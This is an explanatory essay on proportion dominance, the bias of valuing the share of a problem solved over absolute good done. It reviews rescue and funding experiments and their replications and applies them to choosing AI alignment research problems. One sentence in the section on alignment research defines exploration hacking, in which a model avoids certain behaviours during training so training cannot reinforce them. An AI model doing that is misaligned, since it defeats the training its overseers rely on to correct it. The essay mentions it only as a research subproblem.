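# Proportion dominance and the choice of problems in AI alignment research

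## What proportion dominance is and which research decision it could distort

Proportion dominance is the tendency to value an action by the share of a problem it solves, even when another action does more good in absolute terms. *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) asked undergraduates to imagine an anthrax attack on two cities, with a scarce antibiotic that could go to only one of them. In City A, it would save 225 of the 300 people who would otherwise die. In City B, it would save 230 of 920. Sending the drug to City B saves five more lives, but saving a quarter of the victims can feel like a failure compared with saving three quarters. In Bartels's first study, 48% of the side-by-side answers leaned towards the higher share.

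The *reference group* is the whole against which somebody counts a share, in other words the denominator: the 300 people in City A, or the 920 in City B. The *share solved* is the fraction of a stated problem that an action or project removes, here 75% and 25%. The *absolute contribution* is the amount of good done, in a unit common to all the options, here 225 lives and 230 lives. A short formula connects them:

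absolute contribution = size of the problem × share solved

For City A this gives 300 × 0.75 = 225 lives saved, and for City B 920 × 0.25 = 230. The smaller problem comes out ahead only if the ratio between the shares is greater than the ratio between the problem sizes. City A's share is three times City B's, but City B's problem is about 3.07 times as large, so City B comes out slightly ahead. Contributions in a common unit can also be added, so enough antibiotic for both programmes would save 455 people. The formula assumes that every unit of good is worth the same and that contributions add, which does not hold for every problem, since locking only one of two open doors, for example, keeps nobody out.

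The reference group depends on how someone chooses to describe the problem. Bartels recounts a 1997 experiment by Jenni and Loewenstein on a measure that would prevent two traffic deaths a year in Pittsburgh. Some participants read that these were 2 of the 4 annual deaths at one intersection, and others that they were 2 of the 112 annual deaths in southwestern Pennsylvania. Support was higher among those who read about the intersection, although the measure would prevent two deaths either way. The comparison in the anthrax story also changes if both cities are counted as a single group of 1,220 people at risk. City A's programme then saves 18.4% of the group and City B's saves 18.9%, so City B's programme saves a larger share as well as more people. Shares and absolute numbers can rank options differently only when each option has its own denominator.

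Researchers use several other names for this tendency or closely related ones. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, lists "reference group effect", "drop-in-the-bucket thinking" and "psychophysical numbing". The philosopher Peter Unger used "futility thinking" for people's tendency to feel less obliged to save a few lives when a vast number of others are at risk. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, trace the term "proportion dominance" to work by Slovic and colleagues in 2002.

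### Two forms and three ways of judging

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, distinguishes two forms of the preference for higher shares. A person shows the *weak form* by preferring the higher share when both options do the same absolute good, such as helping 6 of 6 patients rather than 6 of 100. A person shows the *strong form* by preferring the higher share even though that option does less absolute good, such as helping 4 of 4 patients rather than 6 of 100.

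Mata makes the same distinction with two burning houses. In one version, a rescuer can save all 10 people in a small house or 10 of the 100 people in a big one, so either choice saves the same number. In the other version, the rescuer can save 11 of the 100 people in the big house, so choosing the small house means one more person dies. Evidence for the weak form is not evidence for the strong form, because a person may use the share saved to break ties but ignore it when it would lead them to save fewer people. The strong form matters more for research decisions because two projects will hardly ever do exactly the same amount of good.

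How people see the options also matters, and Erlandsson distinguishes three ways of judging:

- In *separate evaluation* a person judges one option without seeing the others. One group of participants reads only about City A, another reads only about City B, and the experimenter compares their ratings.
- In *joint evaluation* a person judges the options side by side, by rating each of them or by dividing a budget between them. Equal ratings and an even split are both possible answers.
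- In *forced choice* a person has to pick one of the options shown and has no way to rate them equal.

Erlandsson illustrates the difference between separate and joint evaluation with Hsee's study of second-hand goods. One dictionary had 5,000 entries and was in mint condition; another had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one offered more, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. A torn cover looks bad on its own, but few people know whether 5,000 entries is a lot until they see another number. *Evaluability* is how easily a person can judge a quantity good or bad with nothing to compare it to. A percentage has higher evaluability than a count of lives because everyone knows that percentages run from 0 to 100.

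Forced choice can reveal a preference that does not show up in ratings. Erlandsson notes that when people choose between two options they have rated as equally attractive, they tend to take the one that is better on whichever attribute they find more prominent. All three situations occur in research funding. A reviewer who scores one application at a time is doing separate evaluation, a panel with a shortlist is doing joint evaluation, and a researcher with one free year and two possible projects is close to a forced choice.

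### Why equal lives count equally

The case against the strong form starts from the argument in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) that "a life is a life", at least in most situations. On this view, saving a given number of people is worth the same whatever share of those at risk they make up, and saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100 in the same circumstances. If each life has the value *v*, saving *n* people is worth *v* × *n*, however many were at risk. City B's programme is then worth 230*v* and City A's 225*v*, so City B's is worth more for any positive *v*.

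The order of rescue therefore makes no difference either. The last hundred people rescued in a disaster count for as much as the first hundred, even if bringing the death toll close to zero looks like the greater achievement. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare a measure that cuts deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 with one that cuts them from 99,000 to 98,000. Each saves a thousand people, but a government might act only in the smaller tragedy because a thousand seems too few to matter in the larger one.

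The Pittsburgh intersection also shows that the share of a problem solved cannot by itself measure the good an action does, because the share depends on how we draw the reference group. If a safety measure's value followed that share, the same measure would be worth a great deal as a solution to 50% of the deaths at the intersection and very little as a solution to under 2% of the deaths in the region, even though it would save the same two people either way.

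Some researchers have reservations about this. Bartels allows that the right answer is hard to identify in debates about social policy, where people also care about fairness and hold political commitments; he meant his own stories to be simpler. Bartels and Burnett add that participants who saw the conflict spelled out, and then rated how much each consideration should count, did not treat the absolute number as the only thing that mattered. There are also practical reasons to favour a smaller group. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues consider whether handing out scarce clean water in a very large refugee camp could start a riot. This sensible worry concerns how many people would survive, so it belongs in the estimate of *n*. Someone who still prefers the higher share after correcting *n* for such effects needs another reason.

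### Scope insensitivity and the streetlight effect

Scope insensitivity means responding about equally to problems that differ greatly in size, whether or not a proportion is involved. *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a failure to adjust one's help to the number of individuals in need. In one study that Erlandsson cites, people who each saw only one appeal were willing to give no more for 200 polar bears than for 100. Proportion dominance produces a different pattern. In *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, Baron (1997) asked people about government medical insurance. They would pay less to cover a disease when more patients were incurable, even though treatment could cure the same number. If they had only been ignoring size, they would have offered the same amount each time.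 The two tendencies can still lead to the same choice, because people who ignore a problem's size have only the share that would be solved to go by.

The streetlight effect is searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which researchers crowd into areas that already have data. In the paper's laboratory game, telling players the payoff of one middling project cut the chance of finding the best project by 56%, compared with telling them nothing. In its model, this can happen even when everyone values every project correctly, because each player finds the known project good enough and leaves the costly exploring to others. Proportion dominance, by contrast, is a mistake about value, and it can occur when people can see both options and both are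 equally easy to carry out.

### The decision in alignment research

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the goal of alignment research as powerful AI systems that reliably act as intended, without unintended or harmful behaviour. It supports a fund, the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The fund's list of topics, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, begins with two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

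Nobody can work on questions of that size directly, so researchers first have to divide them into subproblems. In May 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI explained how it does this. It sketches a safety case, which is the argument and evidence a developer would need to show that a system is safe. It then looks for gaps in the sketch and tries to restate each one as a well-defined problem for specialists in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science. One of its sketches concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems play an argument game that honest answers are supposed to win. The developer would have to defend four claims, including that training has taught the systems to play the game well. One subproblem that bears on this claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. A theorist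 can study this subproblem without mastering the rest of the safety case.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* divides the field differently, listing core problems and counting the research agendas that address each one. It finds 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people shut it down or modify it. These counts measure research activity rather than the size of each problem. UK AISI likewise warns applicants not to treat the amount of detail in its own list as a sign of importance.

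Each time researchers divide the alignment problem into subproblems, they create new reference groups. A team that solves most of a subproblem can truthfully report a high share solved, but readers cannot work out how much the team reduced the total risk unless they know how much of that risk the subproblem accounts for.

In this invented example, a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same and are equally likely to succeed. The total risk from misaligned AI is 100 points. Project A would remove 80% of the risk from a failure that accounts for 2 points, and Project B would remove 5% of the risk from a failure that accounts for 40 points.

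| Invented project | Size of the failure | Share solved | Absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 80% | 1.6 points |
| B | 40 points | 5% | 2.0 points |

Project A looks better, but B removes a quarter more risk. A's share is 16 times as high, but the failure that B addresses is 20 times as large. Even if A's team eliminated its failure completely, it would remove 2.0 points, the same as B. A reviewer who read the two summaries without the column of sizes would see only that A removes 80% of its failure and B removes 5%.

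Real choices are harder than this one. Readers of the anthrax story know how many people are at risk in each city, whereas an alignment researcher has to guess how much of the total risk a failure accounts for, and other researchers may guess very differently. Someone who picks Project A may distrust the figure of 40%, or may expect A to teach the field more. Neither reason involves proportion dominance. UK AISI's alignment team sees researchers drawn towards theoretically appealing or empirically tractable problems, at the expense of others that matter for alignment as a whole. It attributes this to the difficulty of telling which problems are most critical, and does not mention the share of a problem that a project would solve.

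People who choose alignment problems may favour projects like A because A solves a larger share of its problem. This hypothesis comes from experiments in which participants, many of them undergraduates, were given the numbers and asked to judge rescues and medical programmes.

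## What the experiments found and how well they replicate

When two options help the same number of people, people fairly consistently prefer the one that helps a higher share of those in need. When they see only one project at a time, they also rate a high-share project higher on average, even if it helps fewer people. This preference weakens when they see both projects side by side, and no more than half choose the high-share project when they have to pick one. All three attempts to repeat one of the early experiments produced the opposite result.

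### When both options help the same number of people

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues collected their first data in the summer of 1994, when more than a million Rwandans had fled into Zaire. In Study 1, 54 students on an economics statistics course imagined that they were officials of a small developing country and compared four programmes that cost about the same. One would improve roads, one would reduce unemployment, and two would supply refugee camps with clean water. Either water programme would save 4,500 refugees with cholera, but one served a camp of 11,000 people (41% of the camp saved) and the other a camp of 250,000 (1.8%).

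The students first compared each camp with the road programme and with the employment programme, but not with the other camp. The researchers coded the answers from −6 (a strong preference for the domestic programme) to 6 (a strong preference for the refugees). The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. This gap is modest on such a long scale, but chance alone would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. The researchers then asked directly which camp was the better place to save 4,500 lives. Of the students, 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large camp, and 42% saw no difference.

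The 162 University of Oregon students in Study 2 judged one camp at a time. A small country could send a plane that purifies enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day, whichever camp it went to. The eight scenarios combined two camp sizes, two levels of existing aid and two levels of reliability, and each stated how much of the camp's need the plane would meet. The plane would raise the share of need met from 5% to 50% or from 50% to 95% in a camp of 11,000 people, but only from 5% to 7% or from 93% to 95% in a camp of 250,000.

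The students rated the benefit of sending the plane at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59% of the time. Reducing the plane's chance of working to 60% cut the average number of people saved per day from 1,500 to 900, but it lowered the average rating only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size changed the ratings more than five times as much, although it made no difference to the number of people saved.

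Mistakes about the facts do not explain this result. The researchers left out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp. They kept the 23% who thought it would save more in a large camp, a belief that should have worked against the effect. Fear of riots over scarce water does not explain the result either. That fear should count most against a large camp with only 5% of the water it needs, but the ratings for large camps were lower by about as much when the camps already had 93%.

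Study 2 also gives some evidence on whether people like to finish a problem. The students rated a plane that would bring a camp up to 95% of its need slightly higher than one that arrived earlier in the relief effort (5.73 against 5.27). But about the same share would send the plane late in the effort (77%) as early on (75%), a difference well within chance.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, found a preference for saving a higher share of a group while studying why people will spend more to rescue one child from a well than to save one unknown person through prevention. One possible explanation was that an identified victim makes up 100% of their own reference group. In the first study, 127 students, shoppers and campus visitors considered two road-safety programmes. One would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular interchange,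 and the other would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads.

Of these participants, 86 rated the programmes at different points in a longer questionnaire, and 51% rated the interchange higher. The other 41 compared the programmes directly and could call them equally important. Again 51% favoured the interchange, while 7% favoured the national programme and 41% called them equal. The preference for the higher share therefore persisted in direct comparison, although another preference in the same study disappeared. People rated it more important to prevent certain deaths than uncertain ones, but not when they compared the two cases directly. Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge, however, that a programme saving 25 out of 25 people may simply have looked more effective, more believable or better value for money.

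The Pittsburgh intersection comes from their second study, where the evidence is weaker. Visitors to Pittsburgh airport each read one version of the proposal: 2 of 4 deaths, 2 of 112, or 2 of the 1,700 in the whole state. They rated the project's priority from one to ten, and the researchers adjusted the ratings for each person's general level of concern. The adjusted averages were 0.66, 0.19 and −0.25. This is the predicted order, but the difference across the three groups was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The comparison between 2 of 4 and 2 of 112 involved only 39 people in one group and 35 in the other, and it was not tested separately.

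According to Bartels's summary, Baron (1997) independently varied the number of people saved and the size of the group at risk, and both affected people's preferences. Someone who responds to the share of the group saved may therefore still be paying attention to the absolute number.

The most systematic evidence for the weak form comes from Erlandsson, who ran two online studies with 872 and 778 participants after screening out people who failed attention questions. Participants read about two $100,000 medical projects, one that could treat 6 of 6 patients and one that could treat 6 of 100. In the first study, people who saw only one project rated the 6-of-6 project 79 out of 100 and the 6-of-100 project 44. When participants saw both, the ratings were 80 and 57, and participants gave the 6-of-6 project 68% of a shared budget. When they had to pick one, 84% chose the 6-of-6 project. The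 second study showed the same pattern, with 77% choosing the 6-of-6 project when they had to pick one.

### When the higher share means helping fewer people

Erlandsson then made the higher share costly by cutting the first project from six patients to four. Treatment raised each patient's chance of survival from 20% to 80%, so treating four patients would save 2.4 lives on average and treating six would save 3.6. The results for 4 of 4 patients against 6 of 100 depended heavily on how people judged the projects:

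| Way of judging | 4 of 4 patients | 6 of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation, rating out of 100 | 73 | 44 |
| Separate evaluation, share of a budget earmarked | 44% | 28% |
| Joint evaluation, rating out of 100 | 80 | 63 |
| Joint evaluation, split of a shared budget | 54% | 46% |
| Forced choice, share of participants | 46% | 54% |

When people rated the projects separately, the smaller project scored 29 points higher. The ratings barely reflected the number of patients treated. Cutting a project from treating 6 of 6 patients to 4 of 4 lowered its rating by about 6 points, while adding 94 patients whom the project could not treat lowered it by 35. When the projects were shown side by side, the smaller one was still rated higher, but the budget split was too close to even to rule out chance. When people had to choose one project, 33 picked the smaller and 38 the larger, a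 difference that is also consistent with chance.

The second study replaced 4 of 4 with 4 of 5, so that neither project would treat everybody. In separate ratings, the project with the higher share again scored well above the other, 74 to 50, so this preference does not depend on solving the whole problem. The gap was smaller in joint ratings, 70 to 58. Participants divided the budget almost exactly in half, and when they had to pick one project, 38% chose the one with the higher share. That percentage was lower than in the first study, but only 58 and 71 people made the choice in the two studies, so the difference could easily be chance.

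Some of the forced choices may have been random. Erlandsson suggested a random number generator to participants who found the projects equally attractive, but did not record how many used it. Random picks pull the result towards 50%, so a result near 50% can come from a mixture of people with firm preferences in either direction and people with none.

Bartels also found the strong form in separate evaluation, though the sacrifice of lives was much smaller. His first study gave 44 Northwestern University students ten scenarios, including the anthrax attack, a threatened bird species and factory job losses. In five of them, each student saw only one programme. Average support, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for programmes with a small reference group and 0.76 for programmes with a large one, and 34 of the 44 students gave more support to those with a small group.

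Study 3 by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues most closely resembles a funding decision. They asked 165 students to imagine chairing a charitable foundation, to which three medical institutions had each applied for $10 million to provide a new treatment. Each page described one disease, which had killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people in the past year. The students wrote down the minimum number of lives each treatment would have to save to deserve the money.

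The grant was always the same size, so a student who valued every life equally would have required the same number of lives saved each time. Only 28% did, while 65% required more when the disease was deadlier. The median answers for the three diseases were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. A foundation that used those medians would fund a treatment that saves 9,000 of 15,000 people and reject one that saves 50,000 of 160,000.

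Only 10% of the whole sample required the same share for every disease, while 55% required a larger number but a smaller share as the death toll rose. The students had no information about what $10 million usually achieves in medicine, so some may have based their answers on the death toll because it was the only relevant figure on the page. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence of a settled preference than they first appear.

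### What changes when people see both numbers

The same students then ranked the three treatments, this time with the number of lives that each would save:

| Treatment | Lives saved per year | Share of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 10,000 of 15,000 | 67% |
| Disease B | 15,000 of 160,000 | 9% |
| Disease C | 20,000 of 290,000 | 7% |

Sixty percent of the students ranked the treatments strictly by lives saved, 16% ranked them strictly by share, and 24% followed neither rule. Of the 164 students who completed the ranking, 41 put the treatment for Disease A first, although it would save half as many people as the treatment for Disease C. The students now had the treatments side by side and also knew how many lives each would save. Because Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues made both changes at once, their results cannot separate the effects.

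The 48% that Bartels reports is higher than this but measures something different. In the five scenarios where his students saw two programmes together, they marked one of seven points between a strong preference for the first and a strong preference for the second. The 48% is the proportion of answers on the higher-share side of the midpoint, and the other 52% includes neutral answers as well as answers in favour of saving more. One of the ten scenarios, on buying land for nature preserves, doesn't set share against amount in the version that Bartels prints, because the plot with the higher share also has more acres.

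Bartels's later studies show the typical answer more clearly. On his scale, 0 is the strongest preference for saving more and 1 is the strongest preference for the higher share. Study 2 gave 70 students six side-by-side scenarios, and their answers averaged 0.37 when human lives were at stake and 0.42 for natural resources. The average student therefore leaned towards saving more, but many answers were some way above 0. Bartels treats any answer above 0 as a sign that the share had some influence, which is a much weaker test than whether students chose a programme that saves fewer people.

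The preference may also depend on how much good people must sacrifice. In nine of Bartels's ten scenarios, choosing the programme with the higher share meant giving up between 2% and 5% of the good, and about half of the answers from his first group of students leaned towards it. In Erlandsson's studies, it meant giving up a third of the patients, and between 38% and 46% of people chose it. In the ranking task, it meant giving up half of the lives, and 25% ranked the option with the highest share first. The tasks differ too much for these three results to establish a trend, and Bartels notes that he did not study how the size of the numbers affects the preference.

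### Who shows the preference and whether they endorse it

Bartels expected people who like to think problems through to be less prone to the strong form. His first group of students completed a questionnaire about how much they enjoy analysis and trust their intuition. Those who relied more on analysis leaned less towards the higher share in joint evaluation, with a moderate correlation of −0.37. Thinking style made no detectable difference in separate evaluation. If that holds more widely, choosing analytical reviewers would not protect against proportion dominance when each reviewer scores one application at a time.

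In Study 3, Bartels checked the link by recruiting 54 students who had scored at either extreme of the questionnaire. The 29 analytical students averaged 0.34 on the scale from 0 to 1 and the 25 intuitive students averaged 0.52, a medium-sized difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The analytical students still gave some weight to the share. Bartels accepts that the questionnaire may partly reflect intelligence, which he did not measure.

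The students in Study 2 generally agreed, on reflection, that absolute numbers should count for more than shares. After they had made their choices, Bartels showed them the figures again and spelled out both the shares and the difference in the number saved. They rated the importance of the absolute difference at 0.74 out of 1 and the difference in shares at 0.52, and 49 of the 70 rated the absolute difference higher. Students who had leaned more towards the higher share also tended to report a larger gap between what had influenced them and what should have.

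These answers are some evidence that people regard the strong form as a mistake, but they do not show that people think the share is irrelevant, because an importance of 0.52 is well above zero. Agreement was weaker in Study 3, where the ratings were 0.64 and 0.52, and weaker for natural resources than for human lives in both studies. Participants may also be able to guess which answer the experimenter considers correct from a summary that states how many more people one programme saves.

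Study 4 replaced rescues with everyday choices about money and time. Each of 168 students filled in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. One scenario offered a shopper either $10 off a $20 calculator or an unknown amount off a $100 jacket. A dollar saved is worth the same on either product, so the answer should be $10. Matching the calculator's 50% discount would require $50 off the jacket. In this version, 65% of students answered $10 and 29% gave a larger amount.

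The preference was much stronger for time than for money. Bartels asked students how many hours they would have to save on a ten-hour term paper to match saving four hours on a five-hour one. Only 28% answered four hours, and 62% wanted more. When he fixed the saving on the ten-hour paper at four hours and asked about the five-hour paper instead, 70% would settle for less than four. He could not establish why the effect was so much larger for time, although the hours saved also made up a large part of the work in both versions.

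### The replications that went the other way

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the oldest experiments, Studies 1 and 2 by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, with five online samples from the United States and Britain. The samples totalled 4,799 people, compared with 216 in the two original studies. Study 2 replicated in both attempts, but all three attempts at Study 1 found the opposite of the original preference, with people favouring the programme that would save a smaller share of the refugees.

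The effect sizes below are partial eta squared values. Each is the share of the variation in answers that camp size explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors. The values range from 0 to 1 and do not indicate the direction of the effect.

| Study | Original result | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, each camp paired with a domestic programme | 0.14 in favour of the higher share | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 in favour of the lower share |
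| Study 2, each camp rated on its own | 0.55 in favour of the higher share | 0.62 and 0.24 in favour of the higher share |

The original Study 1 was too small to measure the effect precisely. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to quite large. Sampling error is much less likely to explain the replication results, because the reversal appeared in three separate samples and none of their intervals includes zero. The direction of the Study 2 effect looks secure, but its size is uncertain because one replication found an effect less than half as large as the other.

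Both studies hold the number of lives saved constant, so the reversal challenges the weak form itself. Several differences between the original procedures could explain the different results. In Study 1, students always weighed refugees abroad against roads or jobs at home. They knew the camp's size and the number of lives, but would have had to work out the share themselves. Study 2 had no competing domestic programme. Each page stated the percentage of need before and after the plane's arrival, and each student considered camps of both sizes in quick succession.

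Ziano and colleagues list the way of judging and the comparison procedure among the possible causes, along with political ideology, knowledge and a tendency to put one's own country first. These could work together. Someone inclined to spend money at home may need a serious emergency to change their mind, and a camp of 250,000 people sounds more serious than a camp of 11,000, so the larger camp's size would count in favour of helping. But stating that the plane will raise the supply from 5% to 7% draws attention to how little of the need it meets. This is an inference from the two designs. One way to test it would be to print the percentages in the paired version and omit them when people rate each camp alone.

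The reversal gives research reviewers a reason to look closely at how a proposal presents its denominator. A project may look inadequate if the proposal states the small share of a large problem that it would solve, but important if the proposal states only the problem's size. The replications do not test research proposals, but they show that a larger reference group can push people's judgements in either direction.

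### How much weight the findings can bear

The weak form is robust when people rate the options directly or choose between them. Erlandsson found it in separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choice in two large samples, and the replications of Study 2 are consistent with his results. The weak form is less robust when people compare each option with an unrelated programme, as the reversal of Study 1 shows. The strong form is robust in separate evaluation, where Erlandsson found differences of 24 to 29 points with hundreds of participants and Bartels found a difference in the same direction in a small student sample.

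The strong form does not appear consistently when people judge options side by side. It appears in Erlandsson's ratings but not clearly in his budget splits, and most people in the ranking task ranked by the number of lives. But a substantial minority preferred the higher share in each of these experiments, so proportion may still sway a panel that is comparing a shortlist, particularly if a few votes decide the outcome.

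All of these choices were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to check their arithmetic. Bartels does cite one real decision as an example of the appeal of solving a problem completely. In 1994, after a parasite in its drinking water made people ill, Milwaukee allocated $89 million to improvements that included raising the parasite's removal rate from about 99% to 99.999%. That change would cut the amount that gets through from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, which could be a large gain if many people would otherwise fall ill. The case does not show that the city gave up a better use of the money.

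The participants were mostly students and online workers, with some shoppers and airport visitors. None of the experiments tested professional researchers or grant reviewers on decisions in their own field. Bartels points out that experts and novices differ greatly in how they reason and choose, and that undergraduates have no practice making life-and-death policy decisions. Experience could teach researchers to ask how large a problem is, or teach them that funders reward problems with a clear endpoint.

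Most of the experiments concern lives, and participants had reliable figures for both the number saved and the number at risk. Reviewers of alignment projects have to guess the size of the problem. This could make the share more influential than it was in the ranking task, where the students could read off the number of lives. It could also make reviewers distrust percentages altogether, and these experiments don't show which is more likely.

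## Why people give weight to the share of a problem solved

Whether research reviewers would give weight to the share of a problem solved depends partly on why other people do. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and the one with the most direct evidence is that people believe they do more good when they solve a larger share. Several of the others would explain why people believe this. The experiments concern lives, animals and jobs, so everything below about research reviewers is a prediction.

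### Diminishing sensitivity to large numbers

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in a stimulus by its size relative to what was there before. One more candle is obvious in a dim room and invisible in a bright one. S. S. Stevens later described the pattern with a power function:

felt magnitude = *k* × (actual magnitude)^β

The constant *k* sets the units, and the exponent β is usually below 1. Some studies of brightness put β at 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues proposed that people respond to the number of deaths in a similar way, and called this psychophysical numbing.

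They took an exponent from a study by Summers, Slovic, Hine and Zuliani, in which people judged the death tolls of wars. It was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would feel about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, but that would require an exponent of 0.5.) Applying 0.32 to their comparison of two measures that each save a thousand people, with *k* set to 1, gives these values:

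| Deaths before and after | Felt size before | Felt size after | Felt reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 1,000 | 11.38 | 9.12 | 2.26 |
| 99,000 to 98,000 | 39.68 | 39.55 | 0.13 |

The same thousand lives feel more than 17 times as significant in the smaller tragedy, but this depends heavily on presentation. When people saw the wars' casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99. With that exponent, the thousand lives feel only about 4% more significant in the smaller tragedy.

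Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the same principle into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under uncertainty. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit matters less the farther it is from that point. Someone who thinks of deaths as losses will therefore value a rescue more when it brings the toll close to zero. Someone who thinks of rescued people as gains starts from zero no matter how many were at risk, and will always prefer saving 230 people to saving 225.

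The curve also produces proportion dominance only if people judge each group's deaths separately. In the anthrax story, 995 people die across the two cities if the antibiotic goes to City A, and 990 if it goes to City B. No curve of this kind makes 995 deaths better than 990, so City A looks better only to someone who applies the curve to each city separately. Diminishing sensitivity can explain how strongly people favour the higher share once they judge each city against its own total, but not why they judge it that way.

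The refugee-camp ratings fit the curve only loosely. In Study 2 by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, the plane served 1,500 people, or 2% of the need in a large camp, so about 75,000 people needed clean water. A plane that arrived early would cut the number without water from 71,250 to 69,750, and one that arrived late would cut it from 5,250 to 3,750. With an exponent of 0.32, the late plane should feel more than six times as useful. The students rated late planes less than half a point higher on a nine-point scale, and the difference was about the same in small camps as in large ones. Ratings for small and large camps differed by almost two points. The exponent for wars may not apply to water shortages, but the students seem to have responded mainly to the share of the need that the plane would meet.

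The curve may come from experience. Christopher Olivola suggests in the British Academy Review (2010) that people judge a death toll by its rank among the tolls they remember. Most deadly events kill few people, so a rise from 10 deaths to 20 moves an event above many remembered ones, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 moves it above hardly any. He and Namika Sagara surveyed people in four countries and found that sensitivity to additional deaths declined more as tolls rose in Japan and the United States, where large disasters are rarer, than in India and Indonesia.

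Project A cuts its failure from 2 points of risk to 0.4, and Project B cuts its failure from 40 points to 38. If the exponent of 0.32 also applied to these two invented alignment projects, A's reduction would feel about nine times as large as B's, although B removes more risk. A reviewer who looked at total risk instead would choose B, because it leaves 98.0 points and A leaves 98.4. There is no reason to trust the figure of nine, since it rests on an exponent for wars, but A's reduction would still feel larger with any exponent well below 1.

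### Percentages are easier to judge than counts

Another explanation, evaluability, is that people can judge a percentage on its own but need a comparison to judge a count. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) tested this idea in four experiments with college students. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies in which preferences changed, as they did with the two dictionaries, when people saw the options together rather than separately.

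*The Affect Heuristic* describes a study by Slovic and colleagues that tested the idea with measures to save lives. Two groups read arguments for and against buying new safety equipment for an airport, and rated their support from 0 to 20. People who read that the equipment would save 150 lives gave it 10.4 on average. People who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives gave it 13.6, although 98% of 150 is only 147. The percentage is easier to judge because 98% is clearly close to the maximum, while few people know whether 150 lives is a lot for an airport.

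Counts sometimes influence people more than percentages do. In an experiment by Yamagishi, described in the same essay, people judged a disease more dangerous when they read that it killed 1,286 out of every 10,000 people than when they read that it was 24.14% likely to be fatal. The first risk is about half the second, but more than a thousand dead people may be easier to picture than a probability.

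Evaluability is consistent with the fading of the strong form in Erlandsson's ratings when people see both projects, since a second count gives them something to compare the first to. *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023), a review led by Erlandsson, adds that people give more weight to the number helped, relative to the share, when they have to choose. Its explanation is partly social: most people would find it very hard to justify helping fewer people when everything else is equal. Evaluability is a weaker explanation for why 16% of the students in the foundation experiment still ranked the treatments strictly by share when they could see every number.

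Sensitivity to size usually falls as numbers grow, and this may also be partly because the numbers are hard to evaluate. *When is more better* (2005) gives this explanation and argues that people become insensitive to size when they rely on feeling, have no standard of comparison and see one option at a time.

A reviewer who scores one proposal at a time can immediately judge a claim to remove 80% of a failure, but a claim to remove 1.6 points of risk means little until the reviewer learns that another project would remove 2.0. Proportion dominance should be weaker for quantities that reviewers handle every day, because they already know which values are large.

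### A high share looks like more good done

People might prefer to solve a larger share of a problem because they feel more sympathy for victims in a small group, or because they think their help would achieve more there. Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014) tested both explanations in *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions*. In the first study, 168 students read six stories in which they could help a fixed number of victims, such as 56 out of 60 or 56 out of 560. When the total number of victims was smaller, the students were more motivated to help and thought their help would be more useful, but they did not feel more sympathy or believe more strongly that the victims had a right to be helped.

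The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether the difference in motivation shrinks or disappears after controlling for another variable. Perceived usefulness accounted for the effect. The second study gave similar results. Its 36 participants compared four versions of one story side by side, each with a smaller reference group than the last.

*Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect* (Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström, 2015) tested the same idea against two other reasons why people help. Erlandsson's 2013 conference poster, *Different Mechanisms Underlie the Identified Victim Effect, Proportion Dominance Effect*, appears to report an earlier version of this work and describes the set-up. Forty participants read that they could sponsor a vaccine that would cure 275 children with meningitis. The number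 cured was the same in all four versions, but the reference group got smaller from one version to the next. Perceived usefulness rose faster than distress, sympathy or responsibility, and was the only one of the four that completely accounted for the rise in motivation.

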